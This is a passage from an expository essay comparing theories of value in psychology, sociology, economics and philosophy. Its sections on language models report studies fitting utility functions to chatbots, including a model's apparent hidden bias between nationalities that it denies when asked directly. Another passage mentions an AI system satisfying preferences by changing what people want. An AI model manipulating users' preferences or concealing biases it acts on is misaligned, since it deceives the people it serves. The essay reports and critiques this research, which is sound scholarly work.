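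Hofstede insisted that his dimensions describe countries. His index of power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, combines answers to three questions: whether employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, whether their own manager is autocratic, and what kind of manager they would prefer. The answers correlate across countries but hardly at all among individuals within a country, so the index doesn't measure how deferential an individual employee is.

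To see how this can happen, suppose three people in each of two countries rate how important tradition and independence are to them, on a scale from 0 to 6. The tradition rating comes first in each pair.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Country B | (4, 6) | (5, 5) | (6, 4) | (5, 5) |

Country B has higher averages for both values, so across the two countries tradition and independence rise together. Within each country, every extra point for tradition comes with one point less for independence. B's most traditional citizen therefore cares less about independence than either compatriot, although the country averages would suggest the opposite. Having data on individuals doesn't remove the problem. If a researcher pools all six people and ignores their countries, the correlation is about +0.54,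 even though it is negative within each country.

Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the same thing happens with real data. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants themselves were less likely to be literate than other Americans. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Inferring individual traits from group averages is now called the ecological fallacy. Stanciu mentions that in values research, links between values and wellbeing at the level of societies don't entirely hold for individuals.

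People can also make the reverse error of applying findings about individuals to whole countries. In the invented example, someone who had studied only individuals in country A would expect traditional countries to care little about independence, and would be wrong about country B. Schwartz built a separate theory, with seven orientations, for comparing whole cultures.

### A value that contains its contrary

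For Rokeach and most other psychologists, a hierarchy of values ranks them by how much weight a person gives each one. As Steinert (2023) points out in *A Bridge Between Disciplines*, the French anthropologist Louis Dumont used the word differently. In his hierarchy, the higher of two opposites also contains the lower. For example, the English word "man" has traditionally meant both men and humanity as a whole, including women.

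Dumont applied this idea to the Indian caste system, where he took purity to be the highest value and power to be a lower one that purity encompasses. The priest therefore ranks above the king. But in political matters power is the leading value, and the priest must defer to the king. Both know which order applies in each domain, so the order can reverse without either of them changing his mind.

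If a questionnaire asked the priest to rate purity and power, his answer would depend on whether he was thinking of the temple or the court. Averaging the two answers would suggest that he ranks purity and power about equally, which he never does. Critics complain that Dumont makes cultures look static and leaves little room for people to change them, although he did allow that an idea can rise in rank and come to encompass others.

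Other anthropologists look for value in what people do. Nancy Munn found that the main value on Gawa, a small island near New Guinea, was fame, which people create through exchange. They trade food for more prized goods such as canoes, and eventually for shells that carry renown. A heavy body counts against a person because it suggests they ate food they could have exchanged. This kind of fame is hard to place on Schwartz's circle, which puts esteem and concern for others on opposite sides, because Gawans win renown by giving food to others.

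No theory of value dominates anthropology the way Schwartz's dominates psychology. Steinert describes an international roundtable where participants seemed to agree that their field has no current theory of value, and some doubted that a unified one would help.

### Do values explain what people do?

In the 1950s Franz Adler argued that sociologists can observe only actions, so they might as well treat values and actions as the same thing. Ann Swidler's objection in 1986 was more damaging because she offered an alternative. Culture, she argued, gives people a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles. They use it to build "strategies of action", which are general ways of organising a life, such as depending on a network of relatives or selling one's skills in a market.

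Swidler's first example is a debate about poverty. Some scholars had claimed that poor Americans stay poor because they hold different values, but surveys repeatedly found that poor young people valued education and intended to go to college. Asked why he hadn't taken the usual steps towards a middle-class career, such a person might answer, she thinks, "Who, me?" He wants the career but is unfamiliar with the manners, know-how and expectations it requires, and he is good at other things, such as judging who is a loyal friend.

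Her second example is Weber's account of Protestantism, which traced the self-discipline of early capitalists to the Calvinists' anxiety about whether God had saved them. The discipline persisted after the anxiety faded. Swidler argues that when circumstances change, people often keep their ways of acting and come to value whatever those ways are good for. If values guided action, they would instead keep their ends and look for new means.

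She makes an exception for unsettled periods, when people are learning a new way of life. Explicit doctrines do guide action then, and members of a new sect may share their property because they believe they should. Even in these periods, she thinks, circumstances determine which doctrines survive.

Swidler's evidence shows convincingly that differences in behaviour need not come from differences in values. It is weaker evidence that values make no difference among people with similar skills and opportunities, because neither example compares such people.

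Some replies began by clarifying the concept. In 2004 Steven Hitlin and Jane Allyn Piliavin argued for reviving the study of values and distinguished values from attitudes, traits and norms. For instance, people experience values as their own motives but often experience norms as outside pressure. These distinctions make it easier to test values separately, but they can't show that values affect behaviour.

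Stephen Vaisey's *Motivation and justification* (2009) provides evidence that people may act on their values even when they explain them poorly. Vaisey distinguished the values people can explain from those that guide them in practice, and used a study that interviewed young Americans more than once. They couldn't state clear principles for judging right and wrong. But when they chose from a short list of ways to decide a difficult moral question, such as doing what would make them happy or doing what God or scripture says, their choices strongly predicted what they did later.

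Miles (2015), in *Using Culture and Identities to Improve Models of Action*, tested the link more widely. Using data from 25 European countries, he found that values predicted 15 behaviours in areas such as family life and religion, though not the same ones in every country. Respondents reported their own behaviour, so some of the link could come from people describing themselves consistently. In an online survey, Miles also asked participants to decide how many tickets to give away, with some participants under extra mental load. He concluded that values can influence decisions quickly and automatically.

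Much of Swidler's account is compatible with these findings, and Miles himself argues that people need the right cultural skills to act on their identities. Lizardo, in *The shallowness of deep culture or the deepness of shallow culture?*, describes the dispute as being about whether culture works from the inside out or from the outside in. Abramson, in *From "Either-Or" to "When and How"*, rejects that choice and argues that motives, resources and meanings all shape action, and that which of them matters most depends on the context. This view fits the differences Miles found between countries better than either extreme does.

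### Standards that change with the situation

The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot studied how people justify themselves when others disagree with them. In *On Justification*, first published in French in 1991, they described six "orders of worth", each with its own standard for deciding who or what deserves more. In the market order, the standard is what sells; in the industrial order, efficiency; in the civic order, the common interest; in the domestic order, trust and seniority; in the inspired order, creativity; and in the order of fame, public recognition. They drew the six orders from classic works of political philosophy, such as Adam Smith's work for the market order, and found the same arguments in modern workplace handbooks.

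Each order has its own tests. Output figures can show that a worker is efficient, but not that he is a trustworthy friend. People also move between orders. A shop owner may justify a price by what customers will pay, then give her nephew a job because he is family, and a colleague can criticise the hiring by market standards. Weber thought such conflicts were irreconcilable, but Boltanski and Thévenot held that people often find compromises, such as a promotion scheme that counts both seniority and performance.

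If they are right, how much the shop owner values efficiency depends on what she is deciding and whom she has to convince. But the theory describes justifications better than it predicts which one a person will offer. It also leaves open whether the reasons people give in public are the ones that moved them, and Vaisey found a gap between the two. The list of six orders isn't fixed, since Boltanski later added one for a world of networks and projects.

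### The ageing parent as a question of duty

A sociologist would first consider the person who is thinking of leaving a well-paid job to look after a parent as a son or daughter, a role with expectations that other people will enforce. Some families expect the eldest son to take the parent in, others expect an unmarried daughter to do so, and in some countries most people would turn to a public service for care. The World Values Survey has asked whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. A country's average answer suggests what the relatives are likely to expect, but doesn't show whether this person agrees with them.

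In Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck's terms, people who put the past first and relate to one another by rank will probably see caring for the parent at home as the obvious choice, and will fit earning a salary around it. Swidler's account suggests that values may not decide the matter. Someone who has always relied on relatives will know how to run a household that includes someone who needs care, and whom to ask for help, while someone who has lived by selling professional skills may honour the parent just as much but hire a nurse.

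The same person may also give different reasons in different places. Explaining the decision to a manager calls for talking about notice periods and workload, which belong to the industrial order, while a conversation at the parent's bedside belongs to the domestic one. A chatbot might reply, "Your brothers should be sharing this with you." That is a claim about who owes what to whom, and it doesn't rank family against career. A scoring scheme built on personal goals would have to record it as benevolence or conformity, or leave it out.

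## Values as preferences: economics

An economist could describe the decision about the ageing parent without mentioning duty, benevolence or family roles. The person either keeps the job or leaves it. Economists explain such choices by preferences, where psychologists and sociologists often explain them by values.

### Orderings and utility functions

A preference is a person's comparison of two options, such as Ana liking tea more than coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from desires on this basis, since Ana can desire tea without comparing it to anything. Her preference ordering is the set of all her comparisons. Economists write *x* ≻ *y* if she prefers *x* to *y*, and *x* ~ *y* if she is indifferent between them.

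Economists usually assume that a person's preference ordering meets two conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the person considers *x* at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, they also consider *x* at least as good as *z*. People's preferences aren't always complete. Someone may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda, which is different from considering the two losses equally bad.

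The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and a dealer could repeat the cycle indefinitely. The argument assumes that she keeps trading regardless of her earlier trades, but a real collector might stop after the first round.

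If someone's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number, with *U(x)* > *U(y)* exactly when *x* ≻ *y*. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ordering, and so do 300, 2 and 1. Only the order of the numbers has meaning, so the 300 doesn't imply a stronger preference for tea.

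The economic theory defines values and gives them a structure, but unlike the theories in psychology, it doesn't list them. Anything people can choose between counts as an option, so the theory can't leave out spirituality or good citizenship in the way a list of ten values can. But it also doesn't identify the values behind a choice. If someone ranks living in a monastery above working in a bank, the ranking doesn't show whether they are drawn to God, the quiet or the garden.

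### What choices reveal

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure these amounts accurately, so economists should use only people's rankings of their options. Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that even the newer theories showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and proposed starting from what consumers buy. A preference that an economist infers from a choice is called a revealed preference.

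Suppose loaves and melons cost £1 each, and a shopper spends £10 on six loaves and four melons. She could have bought four loaves and six melons for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. The next week melons cost £2, and she spends £16 on four loaves and six melons, although the first basket would have cost only £14. The two choices contradict each other if her tastes have stayed the same, so an economist can test the theory by checking till receipts for such contradictions.

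The method also gives a measure of welfare. Samuelson wanted to tell from people's choices whether a price change had made them better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. If the shopper can still afford her old basket but buys a different one, she is better off by her own ranking, and the economist doesn't have to decide what is good for her.

Studying choices without asking for reasons avoids several problems with questionnaires. Shoppers have little reason to buy food they don't want to impress a researcher, and they pay for what they choose. They also don't have to explain their choices, which is useful because Vaisey found that young Americans couldn't state the principles that seemed to guide them.

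Economists can use choices as evidence of preferences without defining preferences as choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not adopt that definition and still think of preferences as mental states. Samuelson himself may have held it only briefly. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) argues that Samuelson supported a theory of ranked utilities from about mid-1938, and that he is wrongly remembered as wanting to rid economics of utility.

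### The same donation for different reasons

Three colleagues each give £50 to a hospice collection. The first is distressed by the thought of the patients, the second thinks people with good salaries ought to give, and the third is afraid of looking mean. Judged by this choice alone, all three have the same preference.

An economist can reply that the options were described too coarsely. Giving in public and giving anonymously are different options, and the third colleague would probably stop giving if nobody could see. If a rich donor covered all the hospice's costs, the first might stop too, while the second might look for another charity. Observing more choices can therefore distinguish the motives, but the economist needs some idea of what the motives are to know which circumstances to vary.

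The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, drew a related distinction between sympathy and commitment. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also improves your own welfare. With commitment, you choose something because you think it is right, even though you expect it to leave you worse off than an available alternative. The commentary *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen was criticizing the economist Francis Edgeworth's principle that every agent acts only from self-interest.

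Sen illustrates the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got it. The first boy's annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of politeness while still wanting the large one. His choice would have revealed a preference for the small apple, but it would not have shown that the small apple was better for him.

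Economists can include politeness and duty in a person's preference ranking by saying that whatever people choose is what they prefer, all things considered. This protects the theory from Sen's example, but preferences then no longer show who is better off, which was much of the reason for studying them. In *Rational Fools*, Sen instead proposes replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. A smoker who thinks it would be better not to want a cigarette has a ranking that puts the cigarette first, but would prefer to have one that doesn't.

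### Goods that no money can buy

Some people would refuse any sum of money for a good they consider sacred, such as land where their ancestors are buried. If they always prefer more of this land to less, and consider money only when the amounts of land are equal, their ordering is lexicographic, like a dictionary's, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Such an ordering can be complete and transitive, so these people aren't irrational by the usual standard, and a money pump won't work on them.

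Even so, no real-valued utility function can represent their ordering if land and money both vary continuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* attributes this result to the economist Gerard Debreu. Any amount of land with £1 must score higher than the same amount with no money, so the two scores form an interval on the number line. The intervals for different amounts of land can't overlap, because more land always ranks above less. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as amounts of land, but a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions.

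The result depends on the land being continuously divisible. If it comes only in whole plots, this function represents the ordering perfectly well:

$$U(n, m) = n + \frac{m}{1+m}$$

where *n* is the number of plots and *m* the money in pounds. Three plots and no money score 3, and two plots with £1 million score about 2.999999. Anyone who interpreted the gap as a strength of feeling would conclude that the owner barely cares about the third plot, although no amount of money would make up for losing it.

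Purely lexicographic orderings are probably rare. Someone who had one would give up everything they own for another square centimetre of burial ground, which few people would do even for land they call sacred. Someone who refuses to sell at £1 million might still sell at £2 million, so no finite series of refused offers can prove that their ordering is lexicographic. A lexicographic ordering may still describe how a person thinks about a sale better than a very high price does.

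### When the question changes the answer

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price both. The bet they seemed to prefer therefore depended on how the researchers asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when they need one, instead of relying on one they already have.

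The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in 1979 with experiments that used real money and controlled for other explanations, but the reversals persisted. Plott later suggested that people discover their preferences through practice, so their early answers are poor evidence of what they want. Experience reduces some inconsistencies, especially in markets where people trade often. It helps less with decisions that people face once or twice in a lifetime, such as whether to give up work to care for a parent.

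Another reply treats inconsistent answers as random variation around a stable ranking. That works for someone who picks tea nine times out of ten, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals mostly went in one direction, which random variation doesn't explain. Behavioural economists have also found many cases where people depart from standard economic models, and critics often draw the wider conclusion that people are irrational. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* disputes that conclusion. A model can fail because it assumes, for instance, that people are selfish, which neither completeness nor transitivity requires. This defence works better for a generous donor than for someone who reverses a preference when the question changes.

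### Six preferences in 76 countries

Economists also use questionnaires. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, which asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about six preferences. The questions include self-ratings and hypothetical choices, such as between money now and more money in a year. The researchers chose the questions whose answers best predicted how students in Germany behaved in experiments with real money. This is a stronger test than most values questionnaires have had, though it doesn't establish that the questions work equally well in other countries, such as Kenya.

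| Preference | What it measures | Nearest of Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Willingness to wait for a larger reward | None |
| Risk | Willingness to take chances | Stimulation, loosely |
| Positive reciprocity | Returning favours | Benevolence, in part |
| Negative reciprocity | Punishing unfair treatment | None |
| Altruism | Giving without expecting a return | Benevolence and universalism |
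| Trust | Assuming that others mean well | None |

Only altruism has a close counterpart among Schwartz's values. The survey does not measure tradition, conformity, power or pleasure, and Schwartz's theory has no category for patience. Trust is also an odd item on a list of preferences, since it is at least partly a belief about how other people behave.

Falk and colleagues found that preferences vary considerably between countries but even more within them, so a country's average is a poor guide to any one citizen. In an earlier version of the article, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2017) report that the measures correlate with people's savings, work choices and helpfulness to others, and, across countries, with income and the frequency of armed conflict. The individual-level correlations are better evidence that the survey measures something about individuals. The country-level correlations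 have many possible explanations, including that war or poverty changes people's preferences.

### Fitting a utility function to a chatbot

Researchers can present a language model with as many pairs of options as they like. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs sampled from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked which outcome the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the order swapped, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

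They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where *Φ* converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues searched for the means and variances that best matched the actual choices, then checked how well the fitted utilities agreed with the model's choices.

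The fit improved as models became larger. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles like the stamp collector's, compared with the quarter that coin tosses would produce. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

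The evidence for consistency is strong, but consistency alone doesn't show that the models have values. A program that always picked the longer description would never produce a cycle of preferences, but nobody would say it values length. The instruction to answer "A" or "B" also prevents a model from saying it can't rank the two outcomes. If the model picked "A" every time instead, swapping the order would give each outcome 50% of its choices, the same result as genuine indifference.

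Their most striking results are exchange rates. They fitted a curve, *U(N)* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of *N* units of each good, then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A modest gap in fitted utilities can produce an alarming ratio. If two curves both have *a* = 1, for example, a difference of 2.3 in *b* gives a rate of ten to one.

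Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny favouring one nationality when asked directly. They take the many paired choices as evidence of hidden values. But Lichtenstein and Slovic also got different answers to different kinds of question, and concluded that often no settled preference lay behind either answer. The exchange rates show how GPT-4o chose between short descriptions, and they may or may not predict its advice to a hospital.

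### Reasons behind the ranking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not a full account of human values. A preference records that a person ranks one option above another but not why, and without the reason it is hard to predict what they would want in a new situation. A man who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples better, or he may want exactly that sequence of purchases. In principle, he could even be trying to frustrate his own preferences and succeeding. We can't tell which is true from his choices without making assumptions about how people think.

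In their alternative, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these standards against each other as far as possible, and finally decides. The weighing can leave some options unranked. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may find no common scale for freedom and security. Philosophers call this incommensurability. If forced to choose, the person would still give an answer, and a utility function fitted to that answer would show a ranking the person doesn't have.

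Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems to follow norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds the practical concern that if people form preferences partly by talking to an AI system, the system can score well on satisfying them by changing what people want. These arguments count against using a utility function as a target for how an AI system should behave, even if it summarises choices accurately.

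### What models choose and what they say

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose. The study combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of Schwartz's 56 items, it generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 in all. One task measured how far a model agreed with the value, and the other had it choose between the two actions.

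The answers differed between the two tasks in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues call the misalignment substantial and emphasise a stricter score, F1, which here depends on how well the less common "disagree" answers match. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.56, while random answers would score about 0.3. The mismatch rate is less reassuring than it looks because models agreed with most values. If a model endorsed three quarters of them in both tasks, its answers would match 62.5% of the time even if they were unrelated.

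Some of the mismatches have innocent explanations. In one scenario about work in India, models rejected "social power" but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. That action involves power, but it is also what a competent manager does. In another scenario, a model endorsed loyalty and then chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group. It may have ranked honesty above loyalty in that situation, and an economist would expect the choice to reflect both values.

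The "actions" are also written descriptions, so choosing one is more like answering another survey question than buying a loaf of bread. Shen and colleagues show that a model's rating of a value does not reliably predict its choice in a particular scenario. To find out what a model would actually do, researchers would have to let it act and observe the result.

### The ageing parent as a trade-off

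Suppose the person considering leaving work earns £60,000 a year and could hire a carer for £35,000. Ignoring tax, keeping the job and paying the carer would leave them £25,000 a year better off than quitting. If the person quits anyway, the choice reveals that caring for the parent in person matters more to them than £25,000 a year and whatever else the job offers. It doesn't reveal whether they enjoy the parent's company, feel obliged or dread what the relatives would say.

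It also doesn't show that they expect to be happier. In Sen's terms, leaving the job could be a commitment, which they might make even if they expect to miss the work every day. Their preference may also be less settled than the figures suggest. They might well answer no to both "Would you give up your career?" and "Would you leave your mother with a stranger?", even though the two questions are about the same two options.

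A chatbot that treats balancing work with caring for a parent as a trade-off might suggest working three days a week and hiring help for the rest. This is good advice for someone willing to give up some income for more time. Because it doesn't mention values, a benchmark that scores only explicit appeals to them would probably not score it. But if the person has promised the parent never to leave them in the care of strangers, money may matter only in choosing between ways of keeping that promise. The chatbot would have to ask about the promise before it could give useful advice on working hours.

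## Values as what is worth wanting: philosophy

Psychologists, sociologists and economists study what people value, whereas philosophers mostly ask what is valuable. These questions differ because someone can know what they prefer and still wonder whether they ought to prefer it. A son who would rather keep his job than nurse his father, for example, may worry that this preference is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes four uses of "good". "Pleasure is good" is about what kinds of thing have value. "It is good that you came" is about a state of affairs, "It is good for him to talk to her" is about one person's well-being, and "That is a good knife" compares a thing with others of its kind. Something can be good in one of these senses and bad in another. A good thief, for example, is skilled at stealing, which is bad for his victims and may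 well be bad for him.

Philosophers also distinguish intrinsic value, which something has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because it leads to something else. Money is the standard example of an instrumental good. In Schwartz's survey, people rate how important wealth is to them, but the rating doesn't show what they want wealth for. Philosophers' lists of basic values usually contain only intrinsic goods, so they rarely include wealth.

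### From what people value to what is good

In his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that writers on morality tend to begin with claims about what is the case, then move without warning to claims about what ought to be. He asked them to give a reason for this step, because it seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that an "ought" could follow from premises of such a different kind.

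His point applies to research on values as follows:

1. A survey shows that people hold X dear.
2. From this fact alone, it doesn't follow that X is good.
3. A theory based only on surveys has only facts of this kind to draw on.
4. So no such theory can say by itself which values are right.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose a survey in a slave-owning society had found that most free citizens cherished their right to own slaves. The survey could be accurate, and slavery would still be wrong. Adding the assumption that whatever most people cherish is good would repair the inference, but the survey is no evidence for that assumption, and the example is a good reason to reject it.

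This conclusion still allows surveys to inform moral judgments. If humiliating people is wrong, a survey of what people find humiliating helps to identify wrongs. But the moral premise has to come from outside the survey. Benchmark designers also rely on such a premise when they treat a survey average as the answer a model ought to give.

### If wanting something makes it good

Some philosophers reply that the gap is smaller because value depends on people's attitudes. In the simplest version of this view, something is good for Ana only because she desires it. An accurate survey of her desires would then also show what is good for her.

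But Ana may desire a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned. Most philosophers who take this approach therefore count only the desires she would have if she were well informed. James Griffin defended a view of this kind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), he worried that with this restriction such theories become plausible only by ceasing to be about desire. If Ana wants to learn the piano because she sees it as a real accomplishment, the accomplishment seems to explain its value at least as well as her desire does.

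Other philosophers define the good as what people ought to desire, or have reason to desire. This definition still ties value to people's attitudes, but because it includes an "ought", a survey of what people do desire can't settle what is good. In a well-known counterexample, a demon threatens to kill your family unless you desire something bad. You then have a strong reason to desire it, but the threat doesn't make it any better.

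Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who treats desires as the source of value. People often adjust what they want to what they think they can have. A woman whose family taught her that paid work is not for women may honestly tell an interviewer that she doesn't want any. If her desires determine what is good for her, then a job would not be good for her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a similar case, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either job is like, so he stays, though he might have had a better life outside.

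Counting only informed desires resolves the monk's case, because he lacks information. It may not help with the woman, who could know exactly what jobs are like and still feel that they are not for her. Discounting every desire that people have adapted to their circumstances would go too far. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love coaching has adapted too, and coaching is surely good for her. The theorist needs a further standard to distinguish the two women's cases, such as whether their circumstances were just, and their desires don't supply one. The objection is most damaging to theories that count people's existing desires without correcting them, which are also the theories that surveys could support most directly.

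### One basic value or several

Monists believe there is only one basic value, while value pluralists believe there are several, none reducible to another. Monists accept that knowledge and friendship matter, but they have to explain why in terms of their single value. John Stuart Mill, for example, valued knowledge highly, but he was committed to treating it as instrumental because he believed happiness was the only basic value. G. E. Moore thought knowledge was good in itself.

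The ten values in Schwartz's theory don't settle this dispute. Someone could rate all ten separately and still think that each matters only because it makes people happy. Schwartz's maps show which ratings go together, so a monist can accept them all.

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker defended pluralism by pointing to regret. Someone who rightly skips a concert to visit a sick friend may still regret missing the music. If both options offered only different amounts of the same thing, it would be odd to regret choosing the larger amount. Thomas Hurka replied that monists can explain regret too. If you give ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another, you can reasonably be sorry that the other person got none. That explains why people feel regret, but a monist who thinks only the total matters can't say that anything morally important was lost.

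Monists object that if knowledge and pleasure are both basic values, pluralists must explain what makes them values, and merely listing them doesn't do that. Patricia Marino responds that an explanation with fewer principles is not better if there really are several values. Simplicity is therefore a weak argument for monism unless the single value can also account for most of what people have good reason to care about.

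### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

Well-being is what is ultimately good for a person. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses the same division, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one.

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures mainly by their intensity and duration. Suppose a fulfilling human life of 80 years contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year, and an oyster's life contains a hundredth of a unit a year. By Bentham's measure, an oyster that lived for more than 8 million years would have the better life. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

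Mill answered that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are of higher quality than others. Critics reply that if the higher pleasures are better because they are nobler, then nobility matters as well as pleasure, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more serious challenge. This imaginary machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. It would never break down, and you wouldn't know you were on it. If pleasure is all that matters for well-being, plugging in is the best thing you could do for yourself. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not only to have the experience of it.

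Hedonists can question the intuition behind this judgment. People usually get more pleasure from writing or playing games when they care about these activities for their own sake, so the belief that achievement matters in itself could be useful even if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine. But a belief's usefulness is not evidence that it is false, so the machine still counts against hedonism to some degree.

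Desire theorists have an easier answer to Nozick. If you want to write a novel, your desire goes unfulfilled on the machine, because you don't actually write one. They have more trouble with a drug that Parfit describes, which is free and highly addictive and gives no pleasure, but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. If a life goes better the more desires it fulfils, you should start taking the drug, because you would fulfil an extra desire every day.

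A desire theorist can give priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole, since few people want a life of addiction. But someone could want a very strange life. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. The main objection to desire theories is that they seem to get the explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it is worth doing, and it is hard to see how wanting to write it could make it worth doing.

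Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge and friendship are common candidates. Critics usually complain that such lists are elitist, because they imply that a contented hermit would be better off with friends he doesn't want. One reply is that friendship benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it. Another is that even if friendship would be good for the hermit, nobody has the right to force it on him. A list can also include autonomy, in which case forcing friendship on him would be bad for him in one respect.

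Philosophers decide what belongs on an objective list by careful reflection, and they can reach different results. Hedonists and desire theorists also depend on reflection, since no experiment shows that pleasure is the only thing good for people. Aristotle suggested testing whether a list is complete by asking whether a life with everything on it would lack anything. If adding knowledge would improve a life that already had friendship and pleasure, a list of only friendship and pleasure is incomplete. Schwartz, by contrast, looked for gaps on his maps to check whether he had missed a motive that people already distinguish.

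### Ross's list of duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, developed one of the best-known forms of pluralism. He argued mainly against Moore, who thought that the right action is the one that produces the most good. Ross objected that people usually keep a promise because they made it, without calculating the consequences. If keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal amounts of good, he thought it obvious that one should keep the promise.

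Ross called keeping a promise a prima facie duty, meaning something a person ought to do unless a more pressing duty conflicts with it. He listed the following types of prima facie duty, given here with new examples.

| Duty | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, including an implicit one such as not to lie | Repaying a loan on the agreed day |
| Reparation | A wrong one has done | Replacing a vase one broke carelessly |
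| Gratitude | What others have done for one | Helping a neighbour who once helped |
| Justice | Happiness that people have out of proportion to merit | Objecting when a colleague takes the credit |
| Beneficence | The possibility of making others better off | Giving to a hospice |
| Self-improvement | The possibility of improving one's own character or mind | Learning to control one's temper |
| Non-maleficence | The possibility of harming others | Not spreading a rumour |

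Ross thought that the duty not to harm is usually stricter than the duty to help. Most people agree that it would be wrong to kill one person to keep another alive, although one person survives either way.

Ross offered no formula for resolving conflicts between duties. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if that would prevent a serious accident. In less obvious cases, people have to study the situation and form an opinion about which duty is more pressing, and Ross admitted that it is never more than an opinion. He pointed out that Moore's theory has the same weakness, since anyone who has to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure must also judge which is the greater good without a formula.

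Ross didn't claim that his list was complete, and he was unmoved by the criticism that it doesn't follow from a single principle: "Loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic." Gouveia's six values, by contrast, form a symmetrical scheme.

The facts here are people's considered moral convictions, which Ross regarded as knowledge. He admitted that he couldn't prove them to readers who didn't share them and could only ask those readers to think again. This is a real limitation, because an educated Englishman of 1930 and a Confucian scholar might reflect equally carefully and still disagree about whether honouring one's parents is a basic duty or a form of gratitude.

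### When neither option is better

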